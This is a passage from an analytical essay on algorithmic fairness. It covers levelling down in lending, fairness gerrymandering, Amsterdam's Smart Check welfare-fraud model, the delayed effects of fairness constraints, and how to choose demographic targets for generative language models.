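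When a resource is scarce, a fairness constraint can reduce the total benefit but give the disadvantaged group a larger share of the resource. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a programme with $10,000 to spend on rides to court for 5,000 Black and 5,000 White people, who might go to jail if they missed their hearings. The Black residents lived farther away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money as efficiently as possible led to 730 extra court appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides reduced the total to 710. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the most efficient option, and the equal split was the most popular choice. A person who knows that the equal split means 20 more people will miss court can still reasonably prefer it, which is harder to say of the diabetes rules.

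### Why a good measure can be a bad constraint

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Weerts and colleagues argue that fairness metrics are especially vulnerable to this, because the same gap between groups can have different causes that call for different remedies.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants with a model trained on past appraisals, in which prejudiced managers marked everyone in one group down by about the same amount. A lower cut-off for that group corrects the error almost exactly, and equal selection rates are a sensible target if the groups are equally able. Now suppose a disease is equally common in two groups but more often has no symptoms in one, so doctors diagnose it less often there. The gap in diagnoses is a useful warning that doctors are missing cases. But if a hospital closes the gap by treating more people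 in that group, it has no evidence about which of them are ill, so many healthy people will get a treatment with severe side effects and many sick people will still go without it.

Weerts and colleagues also object to the lotteries that equal error rates can require, because two people with identical records may get different decisions. Under the lender's parity rule, people in A who scored 0.5 may also get different decisions from one another.

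### Unfairness within groups

The burden of the lender's rule also falls very unevenly within A. The 400 people who scored 0.8 keep their loans, and the 200 who scored 0.2 would have been refused anyway, so the whole loss falls on the people who scored 0.5. If most of them come from the poorest families in A, the constraint will have increased inequality within A, even though it was meant to reduce inequality between groups. The approval rates for A and B would not show this.

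Equal rates can also hide unfairness towards people who belong to two groups at once. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a classifier that selects every black man and every white woman but nobody else. It selects half of black people, half of white people, half of men and half of women, so it satisfies demographic parity for race and for sex even though it rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

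The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also reports that common fairness methods often satisfy a constraint for each attribute separately while still treating combinations of attributes very unequally.

An auditor could check every combination of attributes, but twenty yes-or-no attributes produce more than a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is, in general, as hard as a learning problem for which no fast and reliable method is known. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often solve such problems well enough, so Kearns and colleagues train a classifier as a game between two algorithms, one that looks for the most unfairly treated subgroup and one that adjusts the classifier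 in response. On a dataset about crime in American communities, this roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups defined by 18 attributes, and the classifier remained useful.

As with calibration, no method can protect every possible subgroup. Someone has to decide which subgroups matter, and protecting more of them restricts the classifier further.

### A test in eight domains

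Most studies of fairness methods use the same few datasets. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one widely used tool to eight prediction tasks, including criminal justice, law school, lending, health care and education. The tool chooses separate cut-offs for each group without changing the model. Narla compared the gap in selection rates before and after applying it, using up to three types of model for each task.

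The constraint narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5 points. The table covers only gradient boosting models, which combine many small decision trees. It omits one task that reused the law school data. For COMPAS and the census, it also omits groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data.

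| Task | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending scores, by race | 36.1 | 20.0 |
| Law school data, by race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| US census incomes, by race | 30.2 | 7.8 |
| School mathematics results, by sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Health-care use, by race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Consumer loans, by income | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Agricultural loans, by type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

All five failures among the large gaps may be measurement artefacts. Four came from tiny groups, such as the single Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data, whose selection rate can only be 0% or 100%. The fifth disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs using data that the model had not seen. The harm in the nearly fair cases was also small, at most 2.2 points, and the evidence for it comes from only two datasets. The study therefore supports checking the size of a gap before trying to remove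 it, but it is weak evidence for any precise limit.

A narrower gap also does not mean that anyone gained. Before the constraint, the consumer lending model was 2.8 times as likely to predict default for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. Afterwards the rates were about equal, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, twice the true default rate of 20%. A lender that refused all of these borrowers would turn away far more applicants than before, both poor and rich. The constraint may not be the only cause, because the tool also switched to a measure of accuracy that gives more weight to identifying defaulters, and Narla did not test that change separately.

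### The case for equality

Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, so they think levelling down improves the world in at least one respect. But few philosophers care only about equality, and someone who also cares about welfare can say that refusing 200 people in A is better in one way but worse overall.

A more persuasive defence is that equal treatment can express equal standing. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe two contrasting cases. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access to pools, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents. In Benton County, Oregon, officials facing a lawsuit over same-sex marriage stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the matter. Gay and lesbian residents saw this as support, because everyone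 bore the same burden and the aim was to extend marriage to them. Levelling down can therefore promote equality when it is temporary and puts pressure on people who could improve things for everybody.

The lender's rule is hard to see in this way. The lender refuses people in A because doing so costs it little, and B's applicants may never find out. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) argues that taking equal standing seriously would mean rethinking formal models of fairness altogether. If so, equal standing is a poor argument for matching two approval rates. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest one way levelling down might work as a protest. Developers could deliberately worsen a model for the customers a company values most, so that the company could not release it until it worked well for everyone.

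Defenders of constraints can also reply that levelling down is easy to forbid. The lender could require equal approval rates without letting either group's rate fall. It would then approve another 200 people in B who scored 0.2 and earn 1,400. This answers the objection that nobody in B gains loans, but it costs the lender twice as much as levelling down, and about 160 of the new borrowers would default.

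### Helping the worst-off group or guaranteeing a minimum

If the purpose is to help group B, the lender could aim at that directly, either by giving priority to the worst-off group, a target philosophers call maximin, or by guaranteeing every group a minimum.

Suppose we limit the lender's losses under maximin by requiring it to earn at least 1,500, the amount it earns by levelling down. Under maximin for approval rates, the lender keeps its approvals in A unchanged and approves another 100 people in B. Now suppose the constraint is instead a minimum, so that at least 85% of the people who would repay must get a loan in each group. A already meets this, but B needs 14 more borrowers who would repay, so the lender must approve about 70 people who scored 0.2.

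| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Good borrowers approved in A | Good borrowers approved in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 60% | 92.9% | 81.8% | 1,600 |
| Parity by the cheapest route | 60% | 60% | 75.0% | 81.8% | 1,500 |
| Parity with exactly 1,400 loans | 70% | 70% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 1,450 |
| Parity without lowering either rate | 80% | 80% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 1,400 |
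| Maximin, with a profit of at least 1,500 | 80% | 70% | 92.9% | 86.4% | 1,500 |
| At least 85% of good borrowers | 80% | 67% | 92.9% | 85.0% | 1,530 |

For the same profit, maximin gives B 100 more loans and A 200 more than the most profitable form of parity. Equal opportunity earns 1,538, but it lowers A's true positive rate to 81.8% and does nothing for B. The guarantee earns only 8 less, raises B's rate to 85% and leaves A's at 92.9%. Someone who cares about the gap itself will still object that B's applicants do worse than A's under both maximin and the guarantee.

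When the number of loans is fixed and the groups are the same size, maximin for approval rates and demographic parity lead to the same decision. Any split other than 700 loans each would leave one group with fewer than 700, which would reduce the lowest approval rate.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rates and tested them on data about US incomes. Under demographic parity, the selection rate for men fell as the constraint tightened. When they instead required a minimum selection rate for each group, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. For a given degree of equality, this usually reduced accuracy more than the standard method did. A minimum can also apply to the rate at which people avoid a burden, such as a high risk score. On ProPublica's figures, COMPAS gave a low score to 55% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and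 77% of the white ones. If a court required low scores for at least 70% of such defendants in each group, it could not meet that minimum by giving more white defendants high scores.

These targets still depend on what counts as a benefit. If a default harms a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, the lender's original rule already approves everyone in group B who can expect to gain. Another loan at 0.2 would be expected to harm the borrower, so maximin for borrowers' welfare would leave the cut-off at 0.4, as would a rule that counted each benefit to B several times over. To help group B further, the lender would have to change something else, such as the interest rate or the size of the loans.

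## What happens once a constrained classifier is in use

The calculations so far use one fixed set of applicants. A real lender trains its model on past applicants and uses it on later ones, who may be different. Its decisions can also change people, since a borrower who defaults will find the next loan harder to get.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Until then, caseworkers had done the screening. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, yet more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million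 a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The model would only advise. One employee would check each flagged application before anyone investigated it, and another would make the final decision, according to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city gave the model and test results to investigative journalists, and their analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, points out two problems with the training data. The labels depended on caseworkers' subjective judgement, so the model could learn their prejudices. And more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers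 normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

The city chose a fairness criterion that equalises the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so groups should bear that harm equally. It also considered predictive parity, which would equalise the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, but thought this focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions.

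The first model produced these figures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The base rates can be calculated from these figures. If 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants equals 43.9% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating, then about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating and 60% were. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants. As in COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate but also a higher predictive value.

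The city's criterion is also less protective than it sounds. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group. A smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had applications that were in order, so the false positive rate would still be about 35% for them and 26% for Dutch applicants. Someone whose application is in order might reasonably care more about that difference than about the city's measure.

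The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined them without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

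To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so the model was less likely to treat features associated with a foreign background as signs of error. In testing, the nationality gap on the city's measure almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, and the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants grew.

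The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, asked the city to stop the experiment in March 2022, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 live applications.

During the pilot, the model was biased in the opposite direction from before. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.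 It went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions it had already found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### What the theorems explain

The impossibility theorems explain why the four measures disagreed. With base rates of 60% and 47%, no model that wrongly flags anyone can make all four equal across the groups. After reweighting, the gap on the city's measure nearly closed in testing, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, which also fits the theorems.

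Lighthouse Reports writes that reducing bias on one definition will "always result in increased bias according to another definition". The theorems don't imply this, and the city's own figures provide a counterexample. If the city had removed the flag from a random quarter of the flagged non-Dutch applicants, it would have flagged 39.8% of non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 13.3%. The gap in false positive rates would have fallen from 18 points to 7. A third of the non-Dutch applicants still flagged would have been wrongly flagged, as before, so three gaps would have shrunk and the fourth would have stayed the same.

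Such a lottery would be a poor policy because it would ignore everything the city knew about the applicants. The share of non-Dutch applications warranting investigation that were caught would fall from 59% to 44%, the same as for Dutch applications. But the lottery shows that a designer can often narrow several gaps together, even though some gap must remain.

The theorems also don't explain the pilot, because they are about how different measures relate within one population. In Amsterdam, the same measure changed from one population to another. If the new applicants had resembled the old ones and the city had judged them the same way, the gap it had closed should have stayed roughly closed.

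One thing that probably went wrong was the threshold. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56, but the model had learned from data in which about half the cases were positive. Suppose only 7% of live applications deserved investigation, and that the features were otherwise distributed as before among good and bad applications. The odds for an application that scored 0.56 would then be

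0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%. A threshold that looked strict would have been very lenient about what counted as suspicious. Lighthouse Reports also concludes from the large number of false positives that the threshold was too low, and thinks the city could easily have raised it.

The reversal is harder to explain. A different mix of applicants could have caused it, and so could the threshold, because moving it can affect two groups differently. Chance may also have contributed, since dividing 1,600 applications into groups and counting only the mistakes leaves few cases.

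### How loans change later credit scores

Nobody has shown that Smart Check itself changed the people who applied in 2023. This kind of effect is easier to see in lending, where repaying a loan makes a borrower a better prospect and defaulting makes them a worse one. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how fairness constraints affect a disadvantaged group's credit scores after one round of lending decisions.

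In their model, a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by a fixed number of points, and a default lowers it. Refusals leave it unchanged. If repayment adds 75 points and default takes away c, a loan to someone who repays with probability p changes that person's score on average by

75p − c(1 − p)

The change in a group's average score is the sum of the score changes of everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. As the lender approves more people, starting with the safest, the average first rises because most of them repay. It then levels off and falls, and with enough bad loans it drops below what it would have been if the lender had approved nobody. Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve. They use "active harm" for a fall in the average score and "relative harm" for a smaller rise than the group would have had without the constraint.

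If a default costs the lender in the running example 4 instead of 2, a loan is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 57%. The lender then approves only the 400 people in group A and 200 in group B who score 0.8. The cheapest way to reach demographic parity is to also approve 200 people in B who score 0.5. Equal opportunity requires approving about 183 of them. The effect of these extra loans on B's average credit score depends on how much a default lowers a borrower's score.

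| Points lost by defaulting | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +10.0 | +12.5 | +12.3 |
| 100 | +8.0 | +5.5 | +5.7 |
| 150 | +6.0 | −1.5 | −0.9 |

The lender makes the same decisions in every row. The constraints help B when a default lowers a borrower's score by 50 points. When the drop is 100 points, B gains less than it would without the constraints, and when it is 150, B ends up worse off than if it had received no loans. At about 139 points, demographic parity would leave B's average score unchanged. A data set of past applications and repayments would be the same in all these cases.

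Liu and colleagues prove when each result can occur. They assume that any loan a bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never causes active harm, but it may lend too little to do the group the most good. A fairness constraint improves on this if it raises lending moderately, and does harm if it raises lending too much.

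Whether a fairness constraint harms the disadvantaged group depends heavily on the group's size. If the group is small, a bank that must equalise approval rates will hardly change its profitable decisions about the majority, and will instead raise the minority's approval rate to nearly the majority's previous rate. If lending at that rate would lower the minority's average credit score, demographic parity causes active harm. Equal opportunity can also raise the minority's approval rate too far for the same reason.

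Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always safer for the disadvantaged group. When that group's scores have the same distribution as the other group's but are shifted downwards, equal opportunity can avoid harm that demographic parity causes, because it requires fewer extra loans. But equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if, before the constraint, the bank approves a smaller share of that group than of the other but a larger share of its members who would repay. This is possible when there is a lot of inequality within the group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that had the lower approval rate before the constraint.

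Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three rules lowered it. A bank facing losses that large lends so little that a push to lend more is likelier to help borrowers.

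Pushing the bank to lend more to a disadvantaged group is also more likely to help if the bank underestimates that group, since it then lends too little even by its own standards. This gives some support to fairness constraints where people suspect the records are biased. But the model covers only one round of lending and measures a group's welfare by its average credit score. In the model, a refusal does no harm, even to someone who needed the money to keep a business open.

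### When a fairer rule costs less than it seemed

Designers usually choose a rule from a Pareto frontier calculated from old data. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask whether a fairer rule on that frontier can be better for both the lender and the worse-off group once each rule has changed the population.

A lender can give more weight to fairness without losing profit over time, because an applicant just below its cut-off costs almost nothing to approve. If she repays, her score rises and the next loan to her is more profitable. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time, as it would have done anyway. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when marginal applicants cost the lender less later if it approves them now than if it refuses them, a lender that gives little or no weight to fairness could have done at least as well on both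 profit and fairness by giving fairness more weight.

That result is for maximin, under which neither group's approval rate falls. If the target is equality, the lender may also refuse good applicants from the better-off group, so it benefits overall only if the gains from one group exceed the losses from the other. The gains did not exceed the losses in a simulation with American credit scores, where white applicants were 88% of the population and the lender's later losses were lowest when it ignored equality. Under maximin, with the same assumptions, the lender did better by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and leaving the cut-off for white applicants unchanged.

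Whether a loan is better for a person than a refusal depends heavily on the assumption that a refusal lowers their score by 50 points. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, a loan gives a higher expected score than a refusal to anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. If refusals had no effect on scores, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, the threshold would be 67%.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender's accuracy can improve while its policy harms borrowers. In an extreme simulation, credit scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. Lending to more Black applicants made them less creditworthy on average, but the lender's later accuracy improved because more of the people it refused would have defaulted. An auditor who saw accuracy and approval rates rise together might have judged the policy a success.

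Results can reverse again in longer simulations. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reviews work in which enforcing fairness in every round still led to long-term harm or disparity. It also studies the added difficulty of seeing outcomes only for some people. For example, a lender that never approves people who score 0.2 can't find out whether they have become better borrowers.

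People may also respond to the rule itself. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring how a population adapts to the policy in use. Some feedback changes the records without changing anyone's behaviour. If police patrol a neighbourhood more because they recorded more crime there, they will record still more. Baumann classifies such feedback loops by the biases they affect, hoping that designers will anticipate them instead of correcting their effects afterwards.

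Most of this evidence comes from models that rest on assumptions about how people respond, so a particular lender cannot use it to predict what will happen. It does show that the same constraint can help or harm the same group, depending on facts missing from the lender's data.

### Imitating a just world in an unjust one

Fazelpour and Lipton trace such failures to a deeper mistake, the field's habit of copying features of an imagined just world. They draw on critics of ideal theory, especially the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who object that making our world look more like a just one can make it less just. Even if nobody in a just society would take race into account, an unjust society shouldn't necessarily stop doing so, because that would also end policies that compensate for past discrimination.

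A gap between groups doesn't show what caused it. At American universities, demographic parity fails both between white and East Asian students and between white and Black students. Fazelpour and Lipton note that Asian students appear to do better despite a history of discrimination, while the gap for Black students results from one. A metric that requires equal rates doesn't distinguish between the two gaps, so applying it leads to the same remedy for both.

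The clearest example from Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley combines two ideals, that admissions should ignore sex and that they should accept women and men at the same rate. They applied methods that pursue both to data from a graduate programme in computer science. The model was not given applicants' sex, so it reached parity through clues to it, such as field of study. It favoured applicants in fields with many women, such as human-computer interaction, and penalised those in fields with few, such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women in the fields with the fewest women, and gave later applicants a reason to avoid those fields or misreport their interests.

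Comparing groups can miss some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to everyone without reading the files satisfies demographic parity and equal error rates, but still wrongs the prisoners.

Fazelpour and Lipton want decision-makers to start instead from an actual complaint, find out what causes the problem, and ask who is responsible for fixing it. On this view, the impossibility theorems show only that a single decision-maker who controls only their own predictions cannot end every disparity at once. Decision-makers can still use ideals, but they should treat them as hypotheses about what would solve the problem and revise them if they don't work.

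This is a good argument against choosing a metric on the grounds that it would hold in a perfect world. It is less helpful to a lender that must decide today's applications, because knowing that employers underpaid group B does not settle how many risky loans to make.

### Judging the path

Fazelpour and colleagues conclude that people should judge the whole path that follows an intervention, as well as its target state. They discuss an alternative from the political theorist Jon Elster, who thinks nobody can predict the effects of allocation rules well enough to justify them by their results. Elster would remove as much prejudice and known error from the decision procedure as possible, then accept what it produces. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that even Elster allows people to overrule very bad results, which requires them to judge results. Calling a habit of thought a bias also assumes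 some standard of a good decision.

They propose judging paths on three grounds. The first is timing. One policy might quickly reach a fairly good state while another takes decades to reach a better one, and the people harmed in the meantime may not be those who benefit. The second is learning. Early steps can teach us how to do better later, so we can't judge a path just by adding up the good and bad at each moment. Medical trials accept some harm to patients for the sake of such learning. The third is that societies keep changing, so there may be no final state to reach.

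Another is robustness, meaning how well a policy works when conditions differ from those its designers expected. Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton simulated a job market in which only some employers aimed for demographic parity. One version of the policy quickly lost its benefits as fewer employers took part. A version that held up better segregated the workforce, because it drew disadvantaged candidates to the employers that complied and others to those that didn't. A policy that reliably gets close to a good result may therefore be preferable to one that would be perfect if everyone cooperated. Amsterdam's reweighted model looks weak by this standard, because it met the city's criterion on the test data but missed it within about a year.

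The remaining ground is representation, meaning what the designers include in their model of the situation. A lending model that counts each refusal as a loss of 50 points will favour more loans than one that counts it as no loss. Amsterdam did not check how Smart Check treated parents, so it could not see that reweighting had widened a gap for them. Fazelpour and colleagues recommend involving people with different perspectives and aims, partly because they will notice different omissions.

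### Does a path need a target?

It is hard to apply these grounds without some idea of where a path should lead. Fazelpour and colleagues describe robustness as "reaching (or nearing) desired states", and we can call one policy faster than another only if we specify what it is faster at. Technical work on long-term fairness also relies on a target. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) replaces fairness as a fixed constraint on each decision with the aim of fair outcomes "in the limit", which is a target state at a later date. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as a limit on the bank's losses allows. This does not equalise anything, but it still gives the bank a pattern to aim for.

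A defender of non-ideal theory can reply that we often know which option is better without knowing what would be best. For example, a city can act on the judgment that fewer needless investigations are better without a theory of the ideal welfare office. This works as long as one option is clearly better. When a change spares non-Dutch applicants but burdens Dutch ones, the city has to decide how much each effect matters, which again requires choosing between criteria.

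The argument about paths is more convincing against fixed targets than against targets in general, because a designer can treat the target as provisional and check it against what happens to people. The designer can also set a limit in advance on the harm anyone may suffer before the target is reached.

Judging the path could also have changed the question Amsterdam faced in November 2023. The model had missed its target, and Groot Wassink thought it would be very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Some of the team wanted about another 12 months to improve it. To judge that request, the city would have had to compare the needless investigations that further testing would cause with those its caseworkers would continue to cause. It would also have had to estimate the chance that another year would produce something better than either.

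## Choosing a target for generative models

The lender and the city of Amsterdam judge real people, who already belong to groups and whose applications turn out well or badly. A generative model, which produces text or images on request, often has to invent people instead. A request for a story about a chief executive, for example, doesn't specify whether that person is a woman or a man.

### The missing target

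In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, 77% to 100% of the characters were women. Three possible targets are all lower: women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between the sexes would make them 50.0% of the characters. Another view is that fiction need not match any particular share.

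When a model writes a story about an invented chief executive, the character has no true sex, so no single story is an error in the way that refusing a loan to a good borrower is. But a model that makes almost all chief executives women, or almost all men, may still be objectionable. Zheng and colleagues therefore judge the distribution, which is each group's share of the characters over many requests. They call the lack of a justified standard for this distribution the missing-target problem.

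All three figures are below 77%, so women are overrepresented whichever one is the target, and the choice affects only by how much. If a model had made 40% of its chief executives women, the choice would matter more, because women would be overrepresented compared with actual executives but underrepresented compared with residents.

The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) finds that targets such as equal shares of women and men are "largely undefended", and recommends that researchers explain their choice. A metric can also imply a target without stating it. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, measure fairness by entropy, which is highest when every category is equally common, so a designer who maximises it has chosen equal shares as the target.

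### Four commitments

Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reference, which describes a population, from a target, which a model's outputs ought to match. They argue that an evaluator needs four commitments to get from a reference to a target.

The evaluator first states what the model distributes and for what use. In their study, the model distributes the possibility of appearing in a role, such as nurse or chief executive, in a story set in the present-day world. Only the main character of each story is counted. A tool that simulates a real workforce has a different use and might need a different target.

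The evaluator must then decide which population the stories should represent. For a story about a chief executive in the United States, this could be the country's residents or its current chief executives. Zheng and colleagues choose residents because they argue that such a story represents the American public, and that treating some residents as incompatible with the role needs a justification. Workforce statistics show who got the job, which depends partly on schooling, promotion practices and discrimination. Even accurate statistics don't show that stories should repeat that result. Zheng and colleagues would accept the workforce as a target where someone justifies matching it, for instance in a historical reconstruction.

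The third commitment is how to divide the weight. If every resident counts equally, each group's target is its share of the population, and it is the same for nurses as for chief executives. The main alternative is to weight every category equally. The study uses seven categories for religion in the United States, so each would get 14.3% of the characters. That is 16 times the Hindu share of the population (0.9%) and less than a quarter of the Christian share (64%). The result also depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. Splitting Christians into Catholics and others would make eight categories of 12.5% each and raise the Christian total to 25%, with no change in the population. If every resident counts equally, the same split leaves the Christian total at 64%.

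Finally, the evaluator needs data and categories that fit the stories. Population statistics usually record sex, while stories mention gender, so Zheng and colleagues report the gender comparison separately from their main scores. They score race and ethnicity in only five of the 12 places they study because they had no suitable source for the others.

These commitments produce a target and a distance from it, but calling that distance unfair requires two more premises. The first is that unfairness in this setting consists of distance from the best-justified target. The second is that the measured distance is close to the actual distance from that target, which requires enough stories, good population data, and no better-justified target that the evaluator has overlooked. Generating more stories doesn't improve the population data or reveal an overlooked target.

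The premise that unfairness is distance from a target is also open to challenge. A model could depict each religion in proportion to its share of the population and still make every Muslim character a stereotype. It could also match the population's shares of women and of Black people while making every Black character a man, a problem known in classifiers as fairness gerrymandering. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second problem by measuring the largest deviation from the target proportions across intersecting groups. Designers can also use this measure as a training objective, but they still have to supply the proportions.

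### How far the scores move

To see how much the target matters, Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of 51,840 short texts, 8,640 from each of six models. Each model's texts covered 12 places, six roles, and two formats. Half of the prompts told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation, without saying what these should be.

The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. If p is a category's share of the outputs, q is its target share and m is the average of the two, then

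JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

A model that makes every chief executive a woman scores about 0.46 against the actual workforce and 0.31 against either residents or equal shares. The table gives each model's average score for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, using the prompts that asked for these details.

| Model | Target: resident population | Target: equal categories |
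|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 |

A model that matched the population exactly would rarely score above 0.033 by chance, so all six models are far from matching it. Scoring the same texts against a different target changed the score for a given attribute, place, role and format by 0.279 to 0.355 on average. With pass marks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, between 12.8% and 40.0% of these cases, after weighting, switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

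Because the changes went in both directions, the overall scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.07, and only the bottom two models swapped places in the ranking. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal for judging how a model depicts, say, nurses in Brazil, but much less for ranking these six models.

The task behind the scores is also somewhat artificial, because the models were told to state the characters' demographic details. Without that instruction, they usually mentioned race, religion or sexual orientation too rarely for a comparison, so only gender could be measured. The language of the prompt also matters. In a preliminary test of another model, 68% of the characters were women with English prompts, compared with 43% with the same prompts in Chinese.

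### Should characters match the population?

Using the resident population as the target avoids carrying hiring discrimination over into fiction, and it doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the categories. But the case for it is weaker than the case against automatically adopting workforce statistics.

It isn't clear what residents gain from a model that represents their groups proportionally. A Hindu dentist in Ohio is no better off when a model invents a Hindu dentist, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that a fictional appearance benefits each member of a group. A more plausible concern is that readers will come to see some roles as closed to some groups. If that is the concern, exact proportions may be the wrong remedy. Muslims are 1.2% of US residents in the study's data, so a user who asked a perfectly proportional model for 20 characters would have a 79% chance of seeing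 no Muslims. A guaranteed minimum might do more good. Zheng and colleagues allow for one, but point out that someone would have to specify which groups it covers, how high it is and which groups would appear less often as a result.

The rule also can't apply to every attribute. Residents include children, so a model that matched the population's ages would portray some chief executives as children. The benchmark doesn't test age. Running a company doesn't require a particular sex or religion, but being a rabbi does require a particular religion, so someone has to decide which attributes each role may affect.

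Readers may also treat invented characters as evidence about the world. If half of fictional executives are women, a reader could conclude that women have reached equality in business. This would hide women's disadvantage, as the employment agency's model did by predicting equal risk. A novelist writing about sexism in boardrooms would have good reason to want the 33%.

Setting a target also requires choosing a population. Zheng and colleagues defend using the resident population but accept that a better argument could replace it, and they mention citizens, a story's intended readers and speakers of a language as alternatives. Many requests name no place, but for a story set in a named country, resident population is a reasonable provisional default as long as the attribute has no bearing on the role and the user isn't asking for realism.

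### Enforcing a declared target

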